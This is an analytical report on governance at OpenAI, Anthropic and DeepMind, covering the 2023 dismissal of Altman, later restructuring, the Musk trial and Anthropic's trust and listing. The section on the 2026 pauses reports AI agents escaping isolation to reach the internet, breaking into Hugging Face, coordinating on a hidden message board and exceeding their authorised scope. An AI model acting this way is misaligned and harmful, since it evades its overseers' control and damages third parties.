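Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had taken his donations and then betrayed the nonprofit's mission to pursue profit. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of his claims, including breach of fiduciary duty, and let others proceed, including fraud and unjust enrichment. Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman be removed from the board.

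David Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, pointed out that the rules for dismissing the chief executive had changed. A simple majority of the nonprofit board used to be enough, but since October 2025, according to Shopifreaks, dismissal has required two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Musk was paying Schizer, but a misreading of the bylaws would be easy to disprove.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The trial therefore ended in OpenAI's favour without a decision on whether its leaders had betrayed the charity, whether the restructuring served the mission, or whether Altman had misled the old board. Any appeal would have to begin with the deadline, so an appeal court might never decide those questions either.

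The trial mattered more as a source of evidence. It gave the public Kolter's testimony about the delays and the old directors' accounts under oath. The Foundation's directors had not published this information, and it came out only because a competitor with a grudge sued.

### November 2023 under today's rules

Suppose some of today's directors lost trust in Altman, as their predecessors did. The company's board has nine members, and the two-thirds rule counts the votes of all but Altman, the only one who works for OpenAI. The other eight are Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Paul Nakasone and the financier Adebayo Ogunlesi. Six of them would have to agree. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors best known for their work on AI safety, would have no vote.

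Kolter and Christiano could also act through the Foundation, where they do have votes. If its board still decides by simple majority, they would need only four of the eight outsiders to form a majority of its 11 directors. Those six could remove two opponents from the company's board, where their four outsider allies would then make up exactly two-thirds of the six outsiders left. The new threshold is therefore easier to meet than it looks, provided that a majority of the Foundation's board is willing to remove company directors. That would be a far more drastic step than a vote on the chief executive, and it might not stay secret, because Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

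The two-thirds threshold would not have saved Altman in 2023. If it had been the only requirement, two of the board's three outside directors, McCauley and Toner, could have dismissed him without Ilya Sutskever or his memo. Altman's main protection now is who the eight directors are. All but D'Angelo joined after the crisis, and they have learned from their predecessors' experience how much damage a dismissal can do.

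A dismissal would still have to survive the reaction to it:

| Who could resist | November 2023 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Could leave together for Microsoft | Could still leave, for more and richer competitors |
| Microsoft | No vote, but exclusive supplier of computing power | A vote and a very large contract, but no exclusivity |
| Other investors | No vote | Could join Microsoft to remove up to three of the nine company directors in a year |
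| Attorneys general | General supervision of the charity | The same, plus a signed agreement that California can enforce in court |

Staff remain the greatest obstacle to dismissing a chief executive, because nothing in the restructuring obliges them to work for a replacement they don't want. A stock market listing could make a dismissal even harder for the directors. In 2023 employees had to guess how the dismissal had affected the value of their equity. If the shares traded publicly, employees deciding whether to leave could watch the price fall within minutes.

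Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive computing provider, so it is less able to force a reversal by withholding computing power, though a sudden cutoff would still hurt OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would also help it put departing researchers to work. Directors who had learned from their predecessors would settle Microsoft's position before announcing a dismissal, and they could now approach Microsoft as a shareholder with a legitimate interest in the outcome.

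In 2023, directors under pressure to resign might have asked the attorneys general to confirm that the board's duty was to the mission, which would have answered the lawyer who told Toner she was breaching her duties. But the crisis lasted five days, and the notice period in the California agreement is 21 days, so the attorneys general are much better placed to stop a slow restructuring than a revolt that moves that quickly.

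Today's directors would probably never get that far. If a model had skipped its safety review, the committee could hold it back. But if the directors couldn't trust anything the chief executive said, holding back one model wouldn't solve the problem, and they would again have to choose between dismissing him and keeping him.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times in August and September 2026. The trouble had begun that spring, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

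In August OpenAI paused some training and testing as its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, approached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging when a model is safe to release. It announced new safeguards on 18 August and restarted its largest training run ten days later. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

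These decisions cost money and gave competitors time, so they are credible signs that someone at OpenAI would put safety before a launch, but who that was isn't public. OpenAI announced the August pauses as a company, and it isn't known whether Kolter's committee ordered them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. The committee's role in the September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also unknown.

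The difference matters because managers can reverse a pause they chose themselves. They also had their own reasons to be careful, since California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face attack and another attack just before a listing could have been ruinous. A company with no safety committee might have paused too. Only a case in which the committee stopped managers who wanted to go ahead would show that the directors can constrain the company. The two delays Kolter mentioned are the closest cases on record.

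Events in the months before the attack suggest that the committee's oversight was poor, or at least that it could not see enough. OpenAI's staff noticed in May that agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public.

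Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this in time. If the staff didn't understand what they saw, they could hardly have warned the directors, however honest the chief executive was. The outside directors worried in 2023 that Altman was keeping things from them, and by 2026 outside directors also had to worry about things that nobody at the company had noticed.

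The attack came from a test inside the company before any release, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models. Part-time directors can review a finished model on a fixed date, but they can't easily watch thousands of training and testing runs. They could have insisted on better rules for those runs. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for critical models before it had one, but it classified Astra as critical before adding them.

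The company also had fewer people to raise the alarm. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved two more teams after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, the second being Preparedness, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. Closing a team is different from dismissing its members for speaking up, but a committee without its own staff depends on the company's safety researchers to report problems, and repeated closures of their teams leave it worse off.

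### Did the nonprofit keep control?

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as people who largely defer to Altman. On this view, the restructuring completed what the staff and Microsoft had begun in November 2023. It gave investors uncapped shares and votes, raised the bar for dismissing Altman, and left supervision of the company to the people already running its board.

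Weissman overstates his case. The 2023 directors did try to impose the nonprofit's values, and they lost. Kolter later testified about two formal delays, which is the kind of evidence Weissman said didn't exist, though he spoke before that testimony was public.

The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in charge, and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claimed the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". The better argument for the deal is that it gave the attorneys general specific promises to enforce. In 2023 they had only broad powers over the charity. Now they also have a signed list of commitments, with meetings twice a year with the Foundation's directors and every quarter with the company's senior managers.

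That is a real gain, and the attorneys general have shown that they can change OpenAI's plans, but they have divided interests. The first condition in California's agreement is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the opening paragraphs praise the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents the promise to stay as a concession won, alongside those on safety. An official who has just persuaded a company to stay may hesitate to sue it over a vague safety promise.

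On balance, commercial control grew, and the nonprofit's control shrank to the narrow area that the directors of 2023 cared about most. The nonprofit's powers in that area are better defined than those directors' powers were. It is much less clear whether the Foundation would use them against management's wishes, since nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The planned listing will put more pressure on those directors, and OpenAI has not yet confirmed that the Class N shares and the committee's approval right will remain in place afterward.

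## Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's bid for independence

Anthropic, which OpenAI's directors briefly considered as a merger partner in November 2023, had already set up a different check on its management. Its founders had worked under OpenAI's charity, and they did not put a charity above their own company. They sold shares to investors but gave a separate group of trustees, who own none of the company, the right to elect part of its board. DeepMind's founders also wanted outsiders to have a say over their technology, but they had to ask Google for this after selling it their company.

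### A share that only elects directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share in Anthropic. The share earns no money, and the trustees can't sell it. They use it mainly to elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic created this class of stock at the close of its third major funding round, in 2023, and tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company's success.

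The trustees' power to elect directors grew in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed and Anthropic reached certain milestones. The last stage began in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online reference that relies on automated checks.

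The trustees took their time electing directors. They elected their first, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. A year later they elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, although by then they could have chosen three directors. The board later grew to seven seats, four of them filled by the trust, and the trustees added Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

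Kreps resigned in May 2026. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that his seat was still empty on 7 October. The three remaining trust-elected directors sat with Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by the investors with preferred shares. If the board split three to three, Dario Amodei could break the tie as chief executive, unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal. On a release or a change of safety policy, however, management could have won against all of the trust's directors. For more than four months, therefore, the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but did not have a working majority.

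None of the four directors the trust elected was known for work on AI safety. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical LessWrong post, raised this worry in 2024, when the trust had elected only Kreps. The choices are easier to defend if the board's job is to ask managers hard questions. Narasimhan, for example, comes from an industry that must test its products to a regulator's satisfaction before selling them. He and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither has the technical background of OpenAI's Zico Kolter.

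### From effective altruists to a central banker

According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. All five had some connection to effective altruism. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Zachary Robinson was running the American branch of Effective Ventures, the charity whose board included Tasha McCauley. Jason Matheny had founded CSET, Helen Toner's employer, with money from Open Philanthropy. Neil Buddy Shah had been a manager at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and Kanika Bahl ran a health charity that GiveWell recommended.

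The movement also had ties to Anthropic's board and investors. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on the board until Kreps replaced him. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. FTX invested about $500 million in non-voting shares the next year. Measured by seats and money, effective altruists had a far stronger position at Anthropic in 2023 than they ever had at OpenAI.

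Most of the trustees with these ties have since left. Matheny and Christiano, the two with the most expertise in AI risk, had left by May 2024. Matheny left because of a possible conflict of interest, and Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Robinson, by then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, left in January 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining the trust.

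By October 2026, Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security institute, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant.

The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. That fairly describes its members, but the change has one advantage. OpenAI's staff and investors could dismiss Toner and McCauley as members of an odd movement, and Bernanke would be harder to dismiss that way. But trustees who don't know the field depend more on managers to tell them which risks matter.

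The selection process also limits trustees' independence. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with" the company. Consultation may be harmless, since trustees need to know whether a candidate has a conflict of interest, but it also lets managers object to anyone they expect to be difficult.

Another weakness is that trustees can move directly into jobs at Anthropic. Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026, about seven months after joining, to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he acted improperly as a trustee. But the rule against a financial stake applies only while trustees serve, and a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period between the two roles would remove most of the problem.

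### What outsiders couldn't check

The trust operates under a private agreement that neither Anthropic nor the trustees had published by early October 2026. Anthropic's charter also refers to a "Voting Agreement" that loops couldn't find and that might oblige the trustees to choose directors in a certain way. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, described the trust as opaque and said it could block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

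Loops found a more modest power in the charter, which requires Anthropic to tell the trustees in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. If the trustees object, they presumably have to act through their directors. Toner did not have even this right to advance notice, though a rule about transferring a model might not cover the launch of a product like ChatGPT.

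The more serious doubt was about who could abolish the trust. Anthropic had said from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called these rules a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The precaution is sensible, because trustees who choose their own successors might otherwise run the company badly for decades and nobody could remove them. But as the LessWrong post pointed out, readers who don't know the size of the supermajority or who holds the votes can't tell whether the rules are a failsafe or a way for management to take back control.

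The company gave a partial answer in 2024, saying that Amazon and Google, its two largest corporate investors, owned no voting shares and so could not count towards any supermajority. This addressed the fear that the two would remove the trust to protect their investments. It also meant that the founders, employees and other investors held a larger share of the votes.

According to Longterm Wiki, the threshold has been 85 percent of the voting power since November 2025. Before that, it says, either 75 percent or majorities of both the founders and the preferred shareholders were enough. If those figures are right, anyone holding more than 15 percent of the votes could now protect the trust by withholding them. The rule would work well against investors who had fallen out with the founders, but badly in a crisis like OpenAI's, where staff, executives and investors all wanted the same thing.

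### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, made the distribution of votes much clearer. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It now has five classes of common stock, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes as follows:

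| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's seats |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes its own directors |

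A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore outvote every public investor combined. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that public shareholders have "zero voice" in how the company is run, although they do have votes. The founders' control is partly good news for anyone who wants safety to come before profit, because investors who disliked a delayed release couldn't replace the directors who ordered it.

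The founders' gain is harder to reconcile with the trust's purpose. Most accounts say that the trust elects four of the seven directors, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it elects only three by itself and that the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

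Head Topics republishes other outlets' work, so its version should be treated with caution, but it is detailed and consistent with the simpler count. The Standard, relaying Reuters, also reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

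The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to rely on directors to do it, so its power in a crisis depends on whether it controls three seats or four. If it chose four directors freely, it could replace any who refused to dismiss Amodei and have him removed within days. If the seventh director needs the committee's approval, the trust's three directors could dismiss Amodei only by persuading someone the founders had accepted. They would be in a better position than Toner and McCauley, who had two votes out of six, but they too would lack a majority.

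According to thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders may also be able to overrule the trust altogether if they act together with the employees, who would presumably vote their Class E shares. Anthropic's founders and employees may therefore be able to vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave. A vote would be less damaging and open to inspection, but it would also be easier, since nobody would have to give up a job or find another source of computing power. The trust would then be secure only while it had the support of either the founders or the staff.

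The trust's position should strengthen if the founders leave. thezvi expects it to run Anthropic once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, so that a hostile investor couldn't replace all the directors at once. That may be too late if AI becomes dangerous soon, as Anthropic's founders think it could.

### Shares, computers and the cost of a pause

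The listing gave employees more to lose from a sudden decision. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, while most other shares stay locked up for as long as 180 days. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50. If the trust's directors dismissed a founder during the lock-up and the price fell, employees could not sell most of their shares.

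Anthropic also depends on other companies for computing power. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice that amount, and the share sale brought in much more. It could therefore afford a pause of a few months. But the total commitments are nearly seven times the September cash, so Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing for years. A trustee who wanted a long pause would have to explain how the company would pay its suppliers.

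Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Thezvi found a narrower commitment in the filing, which makes slowing down the frontier of AI conditional on the whole industry doing so. The promise is compatible with the filing if Anthropic means only that it will test its own models properly, but not if being confident that a model is safe would mean stopping while competitors went on. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by Head Topics, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

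### Has the trust ever opposed management?

One such test may have come in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more capable. The revision dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the earlier version, the board had to approve changes to the policy in consultation with the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to object.

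There is no public sign that they did. They may have agreed with the change, as a person who cares about safety could, because a company that stops alone may only lose customers and researchers to less careful competitors. Or they may have advised against it and dropped the matter when the board disagreed. These possibilities imply very different things about the trust, but outsiders can't tell which is true because the trustees don't publish their advice.

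Neither Kahn nor loops, writing just before the listing, mentions any occasion on which the trust overruled management. The only use of its power that both describe is electing directors. An unused power can still matter, since managers may drop a plan they expect the trustees' directors to reject. But the record would look the same if the trust always agreed with management, and independent people making such difficult decisions would normally disagree at some point in three years. The trustees' influence would be much easier to judge if they published even a short annual account of their advice and whether the company followed it.

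### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind's founders had less bargaining power. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As a condition of the sale, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that an agreement from the time of the sale would put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created under this board's control. Google never published the names of the board's members.

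DeepMind's founders also spent several years seeking a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a form used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful AI. Hassabis told staff in April that year that Google had ended the talks. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work, which was close to the opposite of what the founders had wanted.

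Google had good reason to refuse. It owned DeepMind outright, supplied its computers and had covered years of its losses, including by waiving £1.1 billion of debt in 2019. Letting the laboratory go would have meant giving up control of research Google had already paid for. The founders could have threatened to resign, as OpenAI's staff later did, and to take researchers with them, but they would have had to find another company willing to fund the work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and Hassabis took charge of the combined organisation.

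DeepMind's founders had their best chance to obtain binding terms before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. Anthropic's founders wrote the trust into the charter while they controlled the company, and investors who bought shares afterwards had to accept it.

### The three companies compared

The entries for Anthropic describe its position after the listing, and those for DeepMind describe its position as part of Google.

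| | OpenAI in 2023 | Anthropic | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to dismiss the chief executive | Four of six nonprofit directors | The company's board; the trust elects four of seven directors, though one may need the founders' approval | Google |
| Access to information | Mostly what Altman and concerned staff told the directors | Advance notice of some actions; little public detail on the rest | No public detail on what the ethics board could see |
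| Staff equity | Large holdings, with a share sale pending | Publicly traded shares, mostly locked up at first | Shares in Google's parent company, whose value depends little on DeepMind's chief executive |
| Dependence on outside computing power | Almost total, on Microsoft | Very high, with about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing | Total, on its owner |
| Who can change the rules | The directors themselves | Reportedly the founders and employees together, even against the trust | Google |
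| Whether anyone used the power | Once, and staff and Microsoft forced a reversal in five days | To elect directors; no known use against management | No known use; Google ended the talks on independence in 2021 |

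## What the episode implies for influence through company boards

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has had directors who dismissed a chief executive, and he was back in five days. Anyone thinking of taking or funding another board seat needs to know how much of that defeat was particular to OpenAI. Pessimists can argue that very little of it was:

1. A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is worth only as much as its ability to make the dismissal hold.
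2. Staff and investors who can take their skills and money elsewhere will defeat a dismissal they oppose.
3. Every leading AI company depends on such staff and investors.
4. Therefore, board seats can't constrain a leading AI company.

The conclusion is broader than the premises, which are only about dismissing a chief executive. Directors who can't replace him may still be able to delay a model or insist on a test.

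### Powers short of dismissal

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay launches. Nobody lost a job over the two delays that Zico Kolter described, and 745 employees seem unlikely to threaten to resign because a launch slips by a month. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors one at a time, which gives staff no single event to rebel against.

But narrow powers can also fail. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe what they consider the only earlier case of directors who chose their own successors and could overrule investors to protect a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a separate board whose independent directors had these powers to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts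 in private.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. The next year Unilever gave that company the permanent right to sell it there. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors. They are challenging the change in court.

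Unilever ran Ben & Jerry's operations, so it could do what it wanted without the directors' help, and nobody there had to threaten to resign. OpenAI's managers also run its operations, but its safety committee is better protected because California can enforce the committee's powers in court. Without that protection, if a chief executive ignored an order to hold back a model, the directors would have to give in or try to dismiss him, as the 2023 board did with Altman.

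### Would a better-run dismissal have held?

Nobody had properly explained the dismissal to the staff, so their revolt doesn't show that they would have opposed every dismissal. Lovely's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes Semafor's charge that effective altruists "seem to be more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The directors ran the dismissal badly, but Adam D'Angelo, who was running his own company and did not belong to the movement, agreed to the same plan.

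The directors also had no operation comparable to Altman's. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) suggests that if the directors had said they were deeply concerned about the safety of Altman's strategy, their objection would have directly concerned OpenAI's core mission. Employees might have taken that more seriously than a complaint about candour. But according to both Emmett Shear and the later inquiry, safety was not the directors' reason for dismissing Altman, and they could hardly have given a false reason when their complaint was about his honesty.

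INSEAD Knowledge puts more of the blame on the founders, arguing that they set the board up to fail. OpenAI's Charter committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. The directors of a company with outside investors would have had to decide when a rival was close enough. INSEAD Knowledge questions whether any six people could make such judgements for all of humanity. It also claims that the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit. That is true of McCauley, who joined in 2018, but not of Toner, who joined two years after OpenAI created the capped-profit company.

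A good explanation would have helped less if the staff were mainly protecting their money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that they were. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to drop a costly commitment. No single shareholder can affect the outcome much, so even one who values the commitment may take the money. Directors who fear such a takeover drop the commitment themselves.

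OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders, but they also gave equity to employees and to the technology companies that supplied their computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profits as much as any investor does and can also bring the company to a halt. If this is right, the boards needed protection from superstakeholders more than from shareholders.

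The theory explains well why OpenAI's board was vulnerable even though investors had no votes, but it explains people's motives less well. The chapter offers only speculation about what happened in November 2023, and some people signed the letter for reasons other than money, as Rosie Campbell testified. Better preparation would therefore probably have won over some staff and slowed the revolt, but the rest could still have done enough damage to bring Altman back.

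### Staff who want AI to slow down

All the leading AI companies depend on scarce researchers and enormous computing power. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Staff at other companies have also seen that a revolt can work. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post compared the OpenAI letter to an informal union and suggested it could embolden other employees to defy unpopular boards.

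But this dependence weakens a board only if the staff side with management. In July 2026, AI company staff signed a call to pace AI development. If managers tried to overrule a safety committee, employees with such views could threaten to quit in support of the committee, and they would be as hard to replace as OpenAI's staff would have been in 2023.

It is uncertain how many employees would support a board that slowed down their own company. Signing a general call for a slowdown requires little sacrifice. An employee may want the whole industry to slow down but object if only her own company does, since her equity would lose value while competitors carried on. The people who feel most strongly also tend to leave. Anthropic's founders and Jan Leike left OpenAI, and a board can't rely on the support of people who now work for a competitor.

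The pessimistic argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that directors can't impose a major decision that most of an AI company's staff oppose. A board seat is more useful when many of the staff share the director's concerns, because she can turn their complaints into a binding decision.

### Structural failure or poor execution

In their 2024 essay for The Economist, Toner and McCauley blamed OpenAI's self-governance structure, which they had hoped could be a blueprint for others. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, which had a charitable mission and a nonprofit in charge. They concluded from its failure that governments must start building effective regulation now.

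This argument depends on the claim that OpenAI was the best case. Its legal protection against investors was unusually strong, but half the directors worked for the company, three seats were vacant and the outside directors had no staff. Another company could do better on all three counts. Toner and McCauley also had a personal reason to prefer an explanation that didn't centre on their own mistakes.

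People with no such stake reached similar conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, who used to work at Twitter, wrote in The Information that companies serve the public good when it aligns with profit, and that they can't police themselves. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita made a more detailed case in the Harvard Business Review. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, Tallarita thought Microsoft's plan to hire Altman amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A competitor can hire a company's people and use their knowledge without being bound by the company's rules, however strict they are. A company that truly ruled out the pursuit of profit would also raise less money than its competitors.

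Tallarita's other objection applies even to a board that everyone obeys. Corporate governance deals with unforeseen events by settling in advance who gets to decide, which doesn't help if nobody can control an AI system or turn it off. According to Board Agenda (2023), he still thought good governance could help for a while, and he wanted directors who see AI's risks differently from its developers and have enough time for the job.

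Critics of how the board carried out the dismissal can accept most of this. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected that four people had put a powerful company at risk and explained themselves only "in the vaguest of terms". The directors could have given a clear explanation under any structure. Their poor execution helps explain why they lost in five days, but more capable directors would also have struggled because of the structure. The practical disagreement is over whether to look for better directors or rely less on directors.

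### Did the dismissal do more harm than good?

The usual worry about directors with a mission is that they will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter think such directors may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no personal incentive to get the mission right. They argue that the directors at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI hurt or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". At OpenAI, Altman returned, most of the directors lost their seats, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies.

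Two cases are a very small sample, and Fried had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes. Murati's departure is also weak evidence that the dismissal backfired, because she had worked to bring Altman back. But the central claim is fair. Toner said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI stronger and better able to achieve its mission, but a few days later she no longer had a vote on how the company pursued it.

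IMD, a Swiss business school, called the dismissal an "own goal" for AI safety in the week it failed, and predicted that people with serious safety concerns would struggle to be taken seriously in Silicon Valley. That prediction looks too pessimistic given that in 2026 OpenAI paused its own training and put Paul Christiano on its nonprofit board. But these events had other causes, mainly the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show that the dismissal was harmless.

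The case for partial success depends on what the public, regulators and courts have learned. Without the crisis, few people outside OpenAI would have known that its directors distrusted Altman, and Sutskever's memo might have stayed private. Witnesses have now described under oath how little the board could see. Legislators and attorneys general can use that testimony when deciding whether to accept a company's promise to supervise itself.

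Both sides need to say what would have happened without the dismissal. Musk might well have sued anyway, since his complaint was about Microsoft and the pursuit of profit, but his lawyers would have had less reason to ask the directors about Altman's honesty. The attorneys general would probably also have intervened, because they were responding to the plan to end nonprofit control. The dismissal therefore deserves considerable credit for the testimony but little for the concessions of 2025.

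### If the directors had waited

Suppose the four directors had kept Sutskever's memo to themselves in November and spent three months checking it, looking for a seventh director and preparing an explanation. The obvious danger was that Altman would find out or that Sutskever would change his mind. Let *q* be the chance of this in any one month, *n* the number of months, *s*₀ the chance that an immediate dismissal would hold and *s*₁ the chance that a prepared one would. Waiting makes a lasting dismissal more likely when

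(1 − *q*)ⁿ × *s*₁ > *s*₀.

If the monthly risk was 20 percent, the plan had about a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of surviving three months. To justify the wait, preparation would have to roughly double the chance of success, say from 10 to 20 percent. If the monthly risk was 50 percent, preparation would have to make success eight times as likely. These figures are invented, but the four had already kept their discussions secret for weeks, which makes the lower risk more plausible.

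Waiting until the employees' share sale closed would also have kept the dismissal from threatening that payout, an advantage the directors may not have considered. The sale closed in February 2024, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Employees would still have held equity after that, but many would already have been paid for some of their shares.

Waiting was also less risky than the directors seem to have feared. Even if Sutskever had returned to Altman's side, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have denied Altman a fourth vote. They found the deadlock frustrating, but it gave them a veto as long as they stuck together.

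That veto could have mattered a year later. Fried and Reiter write that the restructuring plan of December 2024 apparently came partly from SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on an end to the capped-profit structure. Investors would have pushed for this whoever was on the board, but three votes on the old board could have stopped a plan that ended the nonprofit's control. D'Angelo's vote is the doubtful one, since he was on the board that announced the plan. Toner and McCauley could also have gone to court, a right they lost when they left the board. Usually only a charity's directors and the attorney general can sue to enforce its directors' duties.

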